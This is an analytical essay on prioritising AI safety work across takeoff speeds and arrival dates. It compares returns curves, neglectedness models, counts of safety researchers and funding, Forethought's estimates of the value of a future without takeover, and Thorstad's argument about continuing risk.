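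This rule helps determine whether work on Plan C would cut risk by a fraction more than 2.25 times as large as the same work on Plan E, which Greenblatt's figures leave open. If a year of research shifts the log-odds equally in both plans, the fraction is 3.2 times as large, because success is already 80% likely in Plan C and only 25% likely in Plan E. Plan C then comes out ahead of Plan E, as Greenblatt recommends, though Plan D still beats both. The assumption of an equal shift favors Plan E, where hardly anyone would be trying to use the research.

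Extra effort can achieve very different amounts in two situations with the same average chance of success. Forethought gives the example of a campaigner who puts even odds on a city council passing a bill. The members may be undecided, or they may be about to follow a mayor whose mind is already made up, in which case lobbying them will achieve much less. In the formula, uncertainty about c reduces the expected gain by α times the variance of c. If a modeller is certain that a scenario has a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.25α. If they think the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average is still 50% but the expected gain is only about 0.01α.

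Forethought stresses that α varies enormously between problems and can change as effort accumulates. A modeller therefore can't rank scenarios by baseline risk alone. The odds of success could be worse in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, yet each extra researcher could improve them more because so few people would have worked on that scenario.

Other curves give more value to work in high-risk scenarios. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety knowledge reduces the hazard (the rate at which catastrophes occur) by a given proportion. One policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower, so the same work reduces risk by more than twice as many percentage points in the riskier case. When the risk is 99%, halving the hazard raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. On a logistic curve,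 the similar-sounding step of doubling the odds of success would raise it only to 2%. Whether a desperate scenario deserves effort can therefore depend on the choice of curve, a technical matter on which few people have strong views.

### Evidence on returns to safety research

Economists can at least estimate the returns to research that makes AI more capable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does this by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency, which recent estimates put at 3 to 3.5 times a year, with growth in researchers and computing power. But the data are thin, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses other software as a proxy. It cites an estimate from computer chess, with a wide margin of error, that doubling the research input eventually raises efficiency by about 78%.

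Safety research has no equivalent measure of output, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, says that nobody has measured how much it reduces the hazard of catastrophe. Gan's model assumes that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan got this figure by fitting the model to an illustrative example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which a system of risk limits cuts the chance of AI takeover from 75% to 40%. Gan also assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to it, though no experiment supports the square root. Under these assumptions, multiplying that share by 20 makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

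Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a curve on which each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. The key input is the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's entire GDP would remove. Jones's simulations draw this fraction from between 0 and 99%, and the share of the risk that is removable from between 0 and 100%.

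*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates the difficulty of AI safety by comparing it with past projects. Its estimates, mostly produced by AI models, are 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for the Apollo programme and the rocketry behind it. Work on AI safety so far totals 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. The author thinks AI safety is harder than steam-engine safety and probably easier than Apollo. If the difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 15,000 and 3.5 million person-years, each doubling of work adds about 13 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with five in the earlier example. The author also guesses that the field is 10–20% done. If that means 10–20% of the necessary work, the total is between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years, and each doubling adds about 26 points. The comparison assumes that past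 work counts towards the solution, but some researchers believe that safety needs a conceptual breakthrough to which most current work contributes nothing.

Experiments that use AI agents as researchers come closer to measuring a returns curve. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the task was to get a strong AI model to perform at its best when only a weaker model supervised it. In seven days, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. A team of AI agents then closed 97% in five more days and 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000.

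Those results show that some safety problems respond very well to extra labour. They can't determine the shape of C, because the score is capped at 100%, so progress must slow near the cap whatever the true returns are. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reported that the gains vanished in production. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) extended the approach to ten known faults in AI behaviour, but its results cover only faults that tests can measure, and the researchers did not check whether the improvements survived extensive further training.

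The choice of curve is almost as open as it was in 2014. Evidence from other fields makes diminishing returns likely over a wide range of effort, but it doesn't show whether a logarithm or a square root fits AI safety better, or rule out a threshold. Logarithmic returns are a sensible default for someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is. The Center on Long-Term Risk handles that uncertainty by rerunning its spending model with easy, medium and hard versions of the problem.

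### AI researchers in a slow takeoff

During a slow takeoff, AI systems could do much of the safety research. The simplest approach is to count their output as extra effort, which moves the scenario further along the same curve. With logarithmic returns, this makes a human researcher's contribution today less valuable in a slow takeoff.

A thousand AI researchers may not add a thousand researchers' worth of progress. Anthropic suggests that running thousands of agents in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers a case where each agent proposes an idea and someone picks the best. The winner's quality then usually grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 ideas is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best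 of a million only about 4.9. Returns can be better if a few ideas are vastly superior and people can reliably recognise them. This model also leaves out new experiments, which often teach researchers more than further thought does.

The rate of safety progress could also change during takeoff. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have human-level systems to study, followed by rapidly diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project expects time late in takeoff to be especially valuable because smarter AI systems could help with both safety research and governance. If Bostrom is right, even a fairly short takeoff might provide most of the benefit, whereas a long one has a larger advantage on the AI Futures Project's view.

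AI labour could also make some human work more valuable. Anthropic chose a task with a clear score, and notes that most safety research today has none. Suppose success requires solving both the measurable problems and the ones that need human judgement, each with an independent 50% chance, so the overall chance is 25%. If AI researchers then solve all the measurable problems, the overall chance rises to 50%. Adding one percentage point to the chance of solving the judgement problems now raises the overall chance by a full point, up from half a point before. A large amount of AI labour in a slow takeoff is therefore a reason to do more human work on the judgement problems for that scenario, until AI can also do the judging and people can trust it to do so.

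## Estimating how much other work each scenario will get

After choosing a returns curve, a modeller still needs to estimate where each scenario will fall on it, which depends mostly on how much work other people do. With logarithmic returns, overestimating the total work in a scenario tenfold causes as large an error in the estimated value of extra work as underestimating the scenario's probability tenfold.

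### The 2014 case for targeting fast takeoff

In a slow takeoff, the public would see powerful AI arriving and have years to react. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought safety work could then gain as much support as work on climate change, or more. They suggested this might produce hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before takeoff. Researchers would also understand the problem much better, which could make their work several times more valuable.

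A fast takeoff would leave no time for any of this. The world would have to rely largely on earlier work, so each extra researcher-year would count for more. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore recommended focusing on fast takeoff even to people who think it undesirable.

They also considered that a sudden influx of researchers might not be able to replace a long series of steps that each build on the last. They expected the quantity of good work to outweigh this problem, and a slower takeoff would also leave more time for such steps.

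Suppose a slow takeoff adds 200 times as much safety work as was done before it, and a fast takeoff adds none. If returns are logarithmic and success is equally valuable in both scenarios, extra work today is worth 201 times as much if takeoff is fast, so fast takeoff is the better target for anyone who gives it a probability above 0.5%. With square-root returns, the ratio falls to about 14 and the threshold rises to about 7%. Fast takeoff can therefore be the better target even for someone who thinks it unlikely, as long as a slow takeoff really would add that much work.

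### Which problems others will work on

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed affects who works on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. In a fast takeoff, the risk of AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people motivated by existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems first appear as faults in ordinary products, and companies do a great deal of work to fix them.

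Shlegeris concluded that people preparing for a slow takeoff should predict what industry will leave undone, and work on that. For instance, he expected companies to use their current models to help evaluate new ones even if nobody encouraged them to, because the idea is so obvious.

A single figure for other work in a scenario can therefore be misleading. In the earlier invented example, a fast takeoff gets 1,000 researcher-years of other work and a slow one gets 8,000. Suppose success requires fixing both visible and hidden faults. In the fast takeoff, people divide their time evenly between the two, while in the slow one, companies spend 7,500 of the 8,000 on visible faults. Hidden faults then get 500 researcher-years in either case. For someone who works on hidden faults, fast takeoff loses its eightfold advantage, and slow takeoff becomes the better target because it is three times as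 likely.

Other researchers questioned parts of Shlegeris's picture. One expected companies to train their systems in ways that conceal problems, because customers complain only about the problems they can see. Takeover risk might then be no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Another thought that people with other motives already did most alignment research, by most reasonable definitions.

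A third reply was that some work needs a minimum amount of calendar time. If a solution takes eleven years to develop and takeoff lasts ten, it will arrive too late unless somebody starts before takeoff, however many people join later. Some early work therefore keeps its value in a slow takeoff even if it is a tiny fraction of the total work. A model that only adds up researcher-years leaves out this effect.

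### Cotton-Barratt's first model

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt used equations to apply the neglectedness argument to arrival dates, comparing human-level AI that comes soon (within 20 years) with AI that comes later (in 20 to 70 years).

In the first model, one more unit of work is worth p × m, where p is the scenario's probability and m is the chance that the unit solves the problem:

m = k × n ÷ r

Here r is the total resources that the problem will have received by the time AI arrives. The relevance factor n allows for nearsightedness by comparing work today with work done just before AI arrives. The constant k is tractability, which cancels if it is the same in both scenarios, leaving

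value(soon) ÷ value(later) = [p(soon) ÷ p(later)] × [n(soon) ÷ n(later)] × [r(later) ÷ r(soon)]

The last ratio is the other way up because more resources make an extra unit less valuable.

The Future of Humanity Institute researchers who supplied the estimates had discussed the probabilities first, but not the other quantities.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
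| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, later ÷ soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later ÷ soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The medians in the top three rows produce the first model's result, a 3.3-fold advantage for AI-soon.

### When work attracts more work

In the first model, work today has no effect on how much other people do later. In practice, early research can attract students and funders. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, past work instead drives all future growth, and the total grows exponentially until AI arrives.

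If someone raises the total work on a problem by 1% today, under this assumption it will stay 1% higher than it would otherwise have been. On a logarithmic curve, 1% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success whether AI arrives in 10 years or 60. The arrival date therefore stops mattering. What matters is how large a percentage one unit represents, which depends on h, the work that people have already done:

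value(soon) ÷ value(later) = [p(soon) ÷ p(later)] × [h(later) ÷ h(soon)]

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which is the 1.5-fold advantage for AI-later.

The ranking reverses because AI-soon has a disadvantage of about 4.5 to 1 in probability, which its other advantages outweigh only in the first model. There, greater relevance and scarcer resources give it an advantage of 15 to 1. In the second model, today's work grows along with everything else, so decades of later work no longer dilute it, and AI-soon is left with a 3 to 1 advantage from having received less work so far.

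Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. Modest growth in work on AI-later is enough to change the answer. If each researcher-year on AI-later led others to do 2.3 more equally relevant researcher-years, and work on AI-soon attracted none, the two scenarios would tie under the first model. Cotton-Barratt inferred that present work on AI-later is useful mainly for attracting attention and further work, and that people should design it with this in mind.

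The second model, in which work attracts more work, matters less for takeoff speed. If a fast and a slow takeoff start on the same date, this process has the same time to run before each, so only growth during takeoff can favour the slow one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected visible danger to cause that growth. If so, it would happen whatever researchers do today, as in the first model. The second model would fit better if newcomers needed experienced people to train and lead them.

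### How far the 2015 estimates disagree

Multiplying all the lowest estimates, and then all the highest, shows how much the results could vary.

| Model | All lowest estimates | Medians | All highest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: work has no effect on later work | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| Second: work attracts more work | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

A result above 1 favours AI-soon. Cotton-Barratt did not report the outer figures, which are calculated from the published estimates. They are extreme bounds, since it is unlikely that any one person gave the lowest or highest answer every time.

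A less extreme check is to keep the probability ratio at its median of 0.22 and try every combination of the other estimates. In the first model, 19 of the 25 combinations favour AI-soon. In the second model, two of the five estimates do. The choice of model therefore matters at least as much as the choice between most of the individual estimates.

Cotton-Barratt also warns against using the average amount of other work, r, when that amount is uncertain. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value depends on 1 ÷ r, so the modeller should average 1 ÷ r instead. This greatly affects the 2014 argument, because a slow takeoff might not bring the expected surge in other work.

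Suppose a fast takeoff gets 1,000 researcher-years in total, while a slow takeoff has a 90% chance of getting 200,000 and a 10% chance of getting only 1,000 because society never reacts. Extra work is then a little under ten times as valuable in the fast takeoff, because the average of 1 ÷ r in the slow takeoff is the same as if it were certain to get about 9,600 researcher-years. Using the slow takeoff's average of about 180,000 researcher-years instead would give a 180-fold advantage, which is far too high. With a 10% chance of no surge, even an unlimited surge could not raise the advantage above tenfold. The chance that a slow takeoff fails to bring more safety work therefore matters more than the exact size of the surge.

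### Safety work in 2025 and 2026

Far more people work on AI safety now than when Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical safety in 2025 and 500 on policy, governance and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. One reader who remembered 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were researching existential risk from AI that year.

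The 2025 count includes only 85 technical safety staff across Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, about 14% of the technical total. It relies on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and some readers thought it was too low. One pointed out that the 2025 version gave higher estimates for past years than the 2022 version had, and suggested that the latest count might also need to rise by 50–100%.

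A newspaper tally gives a much higher figure for the companies. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reports that Olson counted roughly 373 people focused on making AI safe among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Using this figure would raise the worldwide total from 1,100 to about 1,400.

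Much of the difference comes from what counts as safety work. The 2025 analysis puts OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, described teams that also handle guardrails, evaluations, rules for model behaviour and investigations. A modeller interested in AI takeover would count some of these people fully and others hardly at all.

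Spending by outside funders has grown faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The totals are rough because some money passes through two funders, one large funder has no 2025 figure, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general.

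Companies also supply computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute during 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such figures so that outsiders can track AI development. The estimate so far covers only one week at one company, but it is close to the 5% that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes for its 18-month takeoff.

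None of these counts divides the work by takeoff scenario. Cotton-Barratt and Ord believed in 2014 that the safety community was already concentrating on fast takeoff, which would make that scenario less neglected than the field's small size suggested. To make a similar judgement about today's work, someone would need to go through the main research programmes and estimate how much each would help at each takeoff speed.

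### How much work a takeoff would add

To estimate how neglected fast takeoff still is, a modeller has to compare the work done before takeoff with the work that can be done during it. If the rate of work has always grown exponentially and continues to do so through takeoff, the share of the final total done before takeoff is 1 divided by the factor by which the rate grows during takeoff. For example, if the rate doubles during takeoff, half the total is done before it.

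The table compares two measures, labour and computing power. Labour grows by 25% a year, which is between the rates in the 2025 analysis of 21% for technical staff and roughly 30% for non-technical staff. Computing power doubles every six months, as in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, and a constant share of it goes to safety.

| Length of takeoff | Share of labour that comes before takeoff | Share of computing power that comes before takeoff |
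|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 96% | 79% |
| 6 months | 89% | 50% |
| 18 months | 72% | 13% |
| 5 years | 33% | 0.1% |

By labour, the 2014 premise that a fast takeoff would depend on earlier work still holds. Moving staff between jobs would not change this much. If the four companies in Olson's count reassigned 1,100 people, a tenth of their workforce, to safety for a six-month takeoff, that would add 550 researcher-years. The field has already done between 3,600 and 27,000, according to the estimates in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*

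But measured by labour, the advantage of focusing on fast takeoff is much smaller than Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected. A five-year takeoff would get only 2.7 times as much total labour as a six-month one. Measured by computing power, it would get 512 times as much work, even if the public never reacted. If returns are logarithmic and success is equally valuable in both scenarios, focusing on fast takeoff is justified when its probability is at least 27% using the labour measure, or 0.2% using computing power.

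The truth probably lies between these extremes. AI systems will do some safety research, so counting only people leaves out a large part of the work in a long takeoff. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* describes doubling every six months as a fast case, and five years at that rate would multiply computing power by 1,024. The paper also assumes that progress on safety depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, not the amount. A constant share would then produce the same progress each month, so a five-year takeoff would add only ten times as much as a six-month one.

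Work to date will be a smaller share of the total than the table shows, because takeoff has not started. If a six-month takeoff begins a year from now, work to date will make up 72% of the total labour but only 13% of the computing power. It is therefore still a large part of what a fast takeoff would get if human thought is what is scarce, but a small part if AI can do most of the research and people can rely on the results.

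The prediction of hundreds of times as much work is also harder to fulfil now that the field is larger. Two hundred times the work to date would be 0.7 to 5.4 million researcher-years, compared with an estimated 3.5 million for the Apollo programme and the rocketry behind it. Human labour on that scale would require an enormous national or international effort. If a slow takeoff added 100,000 researcher-years, it would get about 5 to 29 times as much total work as a fast takeoff that added none. That would still considerably favour work on fast takeoff, but slow takeoff could plausibly be more likely by enough to cancel the advantage.

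More money is likely to arrive soon whether or not a takeoff has begun. TNW reports that the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees are estimated at about $370 billion. If these donors gave away 10% a year, they would provide $37 billion for all causes. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive said the total could be around $40 billion a year if donors spend that fast.

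Only part of it would go to safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* estimates $6.84 billion a year for safety in a strict sense, with much of the wealth becoming available in 2028. That would be nearly four times what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. Safety work would miss most of this money in a takeoff that starts and finishes in 2027, but could use it for two years or more in one that lasts until 2030. The money also depends on the value of AI companies, as TNW points out, so it may shrink if AI progress stalls. A model should therefore assume less funding in a stalled takeoff than in one where AI advances steadily for years.

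### Poor or badly aimed work

A surge of safety work could be less useful than its size suggests. Newcomers may be inexperienced, and companies may fix faults that annoy customers without learning how to control more capable systems. One reply to Shlegeris gave the example of a self-driving car whose programmers add 1,001 patches until it behaves reasonably most of the time. The patches make the car safer, but people learn little from them about other kinds of AI.

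Cotton-Barratt's models allow for this by weighting resources by their relevance. Instead of adding up researcher-years, the modeller multiplies each group's work by the fraction that helps with the problem:

r = (early work × its relevance) + (later work × its relevance)

Suppose 1,000 researcher-years come before takeoff, all of them relevant. A slow takeoff adds 200,000 more and a fast one adds none.

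| Relevance of the later work | Relevant total in a slow takeoff | Advantage of work on fast takeoff, before weighting by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 201,000 | 201 times |
| 10% | 21,000 | 21 times |
| 1% | 3,000 | 3 times |
| 0.1% | 1,200 | 1.2 times |

Under logarithmic returns, if slow takeoff is three times as likely as fast takeoff, work on fast takeoff is still the better choice as long as more than 1% of the later work is relevant. Under square-root returns, the threshold is 4%. Poor quality alone is therefore unlikely to defeat the 2014 argument if the surge is this large. It is a much stronger objection if the surge is modest. If a slow takeoff added only 7,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier example, the threshold under logarithmic returns would be about 29%.

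If only the 15 people counted in the 2025 analysis did work bearing on AI takeover, the relevance of OpenAI's 200-person total would be 7.5%. That is probably too low, since the count of 15 is an outsider's guess and evaluations can reveal dangerous abilities.

Relevance could also rise during takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected later researchers to be several times more effective because they could study the systems that posed the danger. If a third of them did useless work and the rest were three times as effective as today's researchers, the average later researcher-year would count as two of today's.

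The decision-maker's own work needs the same scrutiny. In *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a discussion of the 2015 models, Cotton-Barratt suggested several projects for the case where AI comes soon, including studying the most plausible designs for advanced AI, developing ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values. The report accepted that all of them might prove useless.

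If everyone's work is equally likely to be useless, the relevance factor cancels. When only one researcher-year in ten is useful, an extra year contributes a tenth as much, but the useful total it adds to is also a tenth as large. Doubts about the quality of safety research as a whole are therefore no reason to favour either scenario. They change the split only if later researchers would be better or worse than today's, or if today's work would help more at one takeoff speed than at the other.

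## Valuing success in each scenario

The model's remaining input is V, the value of solving the safety problem. Most of the examples so far have held V constant across scenarios. But a world that avoids AI takeover can still go badly. For instance, a small group could use AI to seize power, or a war could kill billions. If such outcomes are more likely after one kind of takeoff than another, preventing AI takeover is worth less in that scenario.

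The quality of the future can matter as much as survival. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) considers a world that has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if it does, a future only 10% as good as it could be. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the 20% risk of catastrophe.

### Takeover impact and trajectory impact

In its January 2026 note on short timelines, Forethought separates two ways of improving the long-term future. Takeover impact is the gain from making AI takeover less likely, and it equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Trajectory impact is the gain from making that future better, for example by preventing coups that rely on AI, and it equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

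Some work does both. Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale from 0 (the value of a future after takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula equivalent to

total gain = change in P × K + new P × change in K

If a project raises P from 60% to 61% and K from 0.20 to 0.21, its takeover impact is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, and its trajectory impact is 0.61 × 0.01 = 0.0061. For someone who works only on preventing takeover, K serves as V in the basic formula.

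### Estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

In Forethought's three scenarios, AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the first, a current American front-runner very likely achieves this, in a world that looks much like today's and has no binding treaties on the most powerful AI. By 2035, AI at today's level or above will have had a decade to spread through the economy, and China might be in the lead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead.

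The two authors, Mia and Will, each estimate K for every date. They assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance of a near-best outcome, and that any of four failures in the next century or so would make such an outcome very unlikely:

- Fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
- Another catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation.
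- Too few of the people with power have good enough values, meaning values that careful reflection would turn into near-best ones.
- People reflect badly, for instance by fixing their values too early, or groups with different values fail to reach bargains that would benefit them all.

Each probability in the table assumes that the world has avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above.

| | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
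|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| K, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| K, recalculated from the four rows | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |

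Mia and Will both rank 2035 highest, but two of the published products are wrong. Mia's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, so the future is worth 1.75 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 one, not 1.93 times. Will's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.042, not 0.043, which raises Will's ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. Both still rank 2035 highest after these corrections, assuming the errors are in the products and not in the factors.

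Mia's K is about four to five times Will's for 2027 and 2035, mostly because Mia is much more optimistic about people's values. This disagreement hardly affects how to divide work on preventing takeover, since that depends only on the ratios between scenarios. It matters more for the choice between preventing takeover and improving what follows, because a lower K makes preventing takeover less valuable and leaves more room for improvement.

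In the first row, for 2027, Mia gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over the rest of the world, and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. Mia gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it gains one. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. By 2045, the American coup risk falls to 7%, but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 50%, which alone contributes 25 percentage points of risk.

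Mia and Will agree on the ranking partly for different reasons. Mia's largest drop between 2035 and 2045 is in reflection and bargaining, from 55% to 40%, because persuasive AI-generated ideas could corrupt people's values. Will's largest drop is in the chance of good enough values, which Will thinks would be much lower if China gained a decisive lead. Their similar ratios therefore support the ranking less strongly than they would if their reasons matched.

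### When to aim at 2027

Work aimed at 2027 has a larger takeover impact than work aimed at 2035 if

risk reduction in 2027 × 0.21 > risk reduction in 2035 × 0.27

The reduction in 2027 must therefore be more than 1.29 times as large as the reduction in 2035 using Mia's figures, or 1.54 times using Will's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should aim at 2027 only if they could cut it there by more than about 1.3 points on Mia's figures, or 1.5 on Will's.

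Those thresholds compare leverage, so they leave out how likely each scenario is. If the 2035 scenario were twice as likely as the 2027 one, the thresholds would double to about 2.6 and 3.1.

An essay in the newsletter Multiplier gives rough figures to compare with them. It treats work as three times as effective in scenarios before 2029 as in those from 2029 to 2036, and a third as effective after 2036. The essay adapts these figures from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and acknowledges that they may be totally wrong. If the figures describe reductions in takeover risk, the 2027 scenario beats the 2035 scenario unless 2035 is more than about 1.9 times as likely (with Will's values) or 2.3 times (with Mia's). The 2045 scenario does badly because both its risk reduction and its K are lower than in 2035.

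Small changes to the estimates could reverse the ranking of the dates by K. If Mia raised three of the 2027 factors by five to seven percentage points each (concentration of power from 76% to 83%, values from 57% to 62%, and reflection from 50% to 55%), 2027 would have the same K as 2035. Mia calls the numbers in the last three rows "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about reflection and bargaining. Both authors initially expected the latest date to have the highest K, and they say that 2027 could easily come first if they repeated the exercise on another day. They place more weight on the principle that models should include K than on their numbers for it.

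### Applying the estimates to takeoff speed

Forethought expects slower takeoffs to come later, so its ratios combine the effects of speed and date. A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and more time to use human-level AI under human control. Forethought thinks this helps most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve, such as catastrophes, less with concentration of power, and least with the corruption of people's values.

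We can roughly estimate the effect through coups alone from Mia's figures. Suppose the chances of American and Chinese dominance stay at their 2027 levels, while the American coup risk falls from 22% to its 2045 level of 7%. The chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power then rises from 76% to 89%, which makes the future about 17% more valuable. Even this may overstate the effect of speed, because Mia also expects the world to be better prepared for coups by 2045.

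Other effects could be larger or work in the opposite direction. Mia thinks a rapid takeoff could leave power with as few as 100 people, which would make good enough values less likely. The effect of takeoff speed on the risk of war is harder to predict. The risk could be greatest at some intermediate speed, because in a very fast takeoff one country might win a decisive lead before its rivals thought of attacking, while a very slow one would leave time for treaties.

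A modeller should re-estimate all four factors for each takeoff speed instead of reusing the ratios for 2027 and 2035. Even if those ratios applied to takeoff speeds, they would not cancel fast takeoff's two-and-a-half-fold advantage in the earlier invented example.

### Advice for workers and funders

The thresholds above explain why Forethought advises experienced people to focus on earlier dates and funders to focus on 2035. If AI research is automated by 2027, people who already understand the field will probably be in short supply. Those who can start immediately could plausibly reduce risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 scenario.

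Funders are less likely to meet that condition, because money takes longer to put to use. If a slow takeoff let them pay for AIs to do research, they could run as many equally skilled copies as they could afford, without recruiting anyone.

Forethought tentatively advises people who want to improve a future without takeover to focus on later dates, such as 2045. Their work is useful only if the world avoids takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely with more time to prepare. The main counterargument is that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing, which gives it a good understanding of human values. If the first superintelligence arrives early, it is more likely to come from the same approach.

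How much such people could improve the future at each date is less clear. By 2045 they would understand the problems better and probably have more resources. But they might have less influence, since the safety community could lose its current close ties to the leading companies if governments took over AI development or China moved ahead. Their work may also need several years to take effect. According to Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, this work is comparatively more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

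The same distinction applies to takeoff speed. If takeover is less likely in a slow takeoff, work that improves the future if takeover is avoided is worth more there. Greenblatt's plans are not defined by speed, but they show how large this effect could be. The chance of avoiding takeover is 80% in Plan C and 25% in Plan E, so the same improvement is worth 3.2 times as much in Plan C. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore be right to prepare for different scenarios if one works on preventing takeover and the other on preventing coups.

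### Worlds that need saving

An average K for each scenario can mislead, because safety work makes a difference only in worlds that would otherwise fail. Forethought illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future is worth 19% of the best feasible one. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. On average, the future is worth 10%.

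Suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. There is a 95% chance that the world they saved was badly run, since 38 ÷ (38 + 2) = 0.95. The expected value of its future is 1.9%, so their success is worth about a fifth of the 10% average.

Success may be worth less in a fast takeoff if takeover happens mainly where companies and governments are careless. On the other hand, AI software might have far more room for improvement than people realise. That would make takeoff faster and takeover more likely, but it would also make success more valuable, because a good future could achieve more with each unit of computing power. Forethought finds the first argument stronger but admits that this is debatable. A modeller who agrees should estimate K for the worlds that extra work would save, not for the scenario as a whole.

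### Thorstad's argument about continuing risk

Forethought's four factors cover about a century. Its paper *The Basic Case for Better Futures* assumes that present actions don't change the chance of surviving later centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) shows how much the risk in those later centuries matters.

Thorstad starts from a model devised by Ord in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity were certain to survive this century, the expected value of the present and future would be v ÷ r, which is five centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and a thousand centuries' worth at 0.1%. The value is lower when the risk is high because people who avoid one catastrophe will probably soon face another.

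In this model, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as cutting it from 2% to 1%. The first cut removes ten times as many percentage points, but each point is worth a tenth as much. Thorstad concludes that high estimates of existential risk do not strengthen the case for reducing it, and in many variations of the model they weaken it.

The conclusion changes if humanity is in a "time of perils", after which risk falls to a low level. The next table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if risk is 20% per century until the perils end.

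| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
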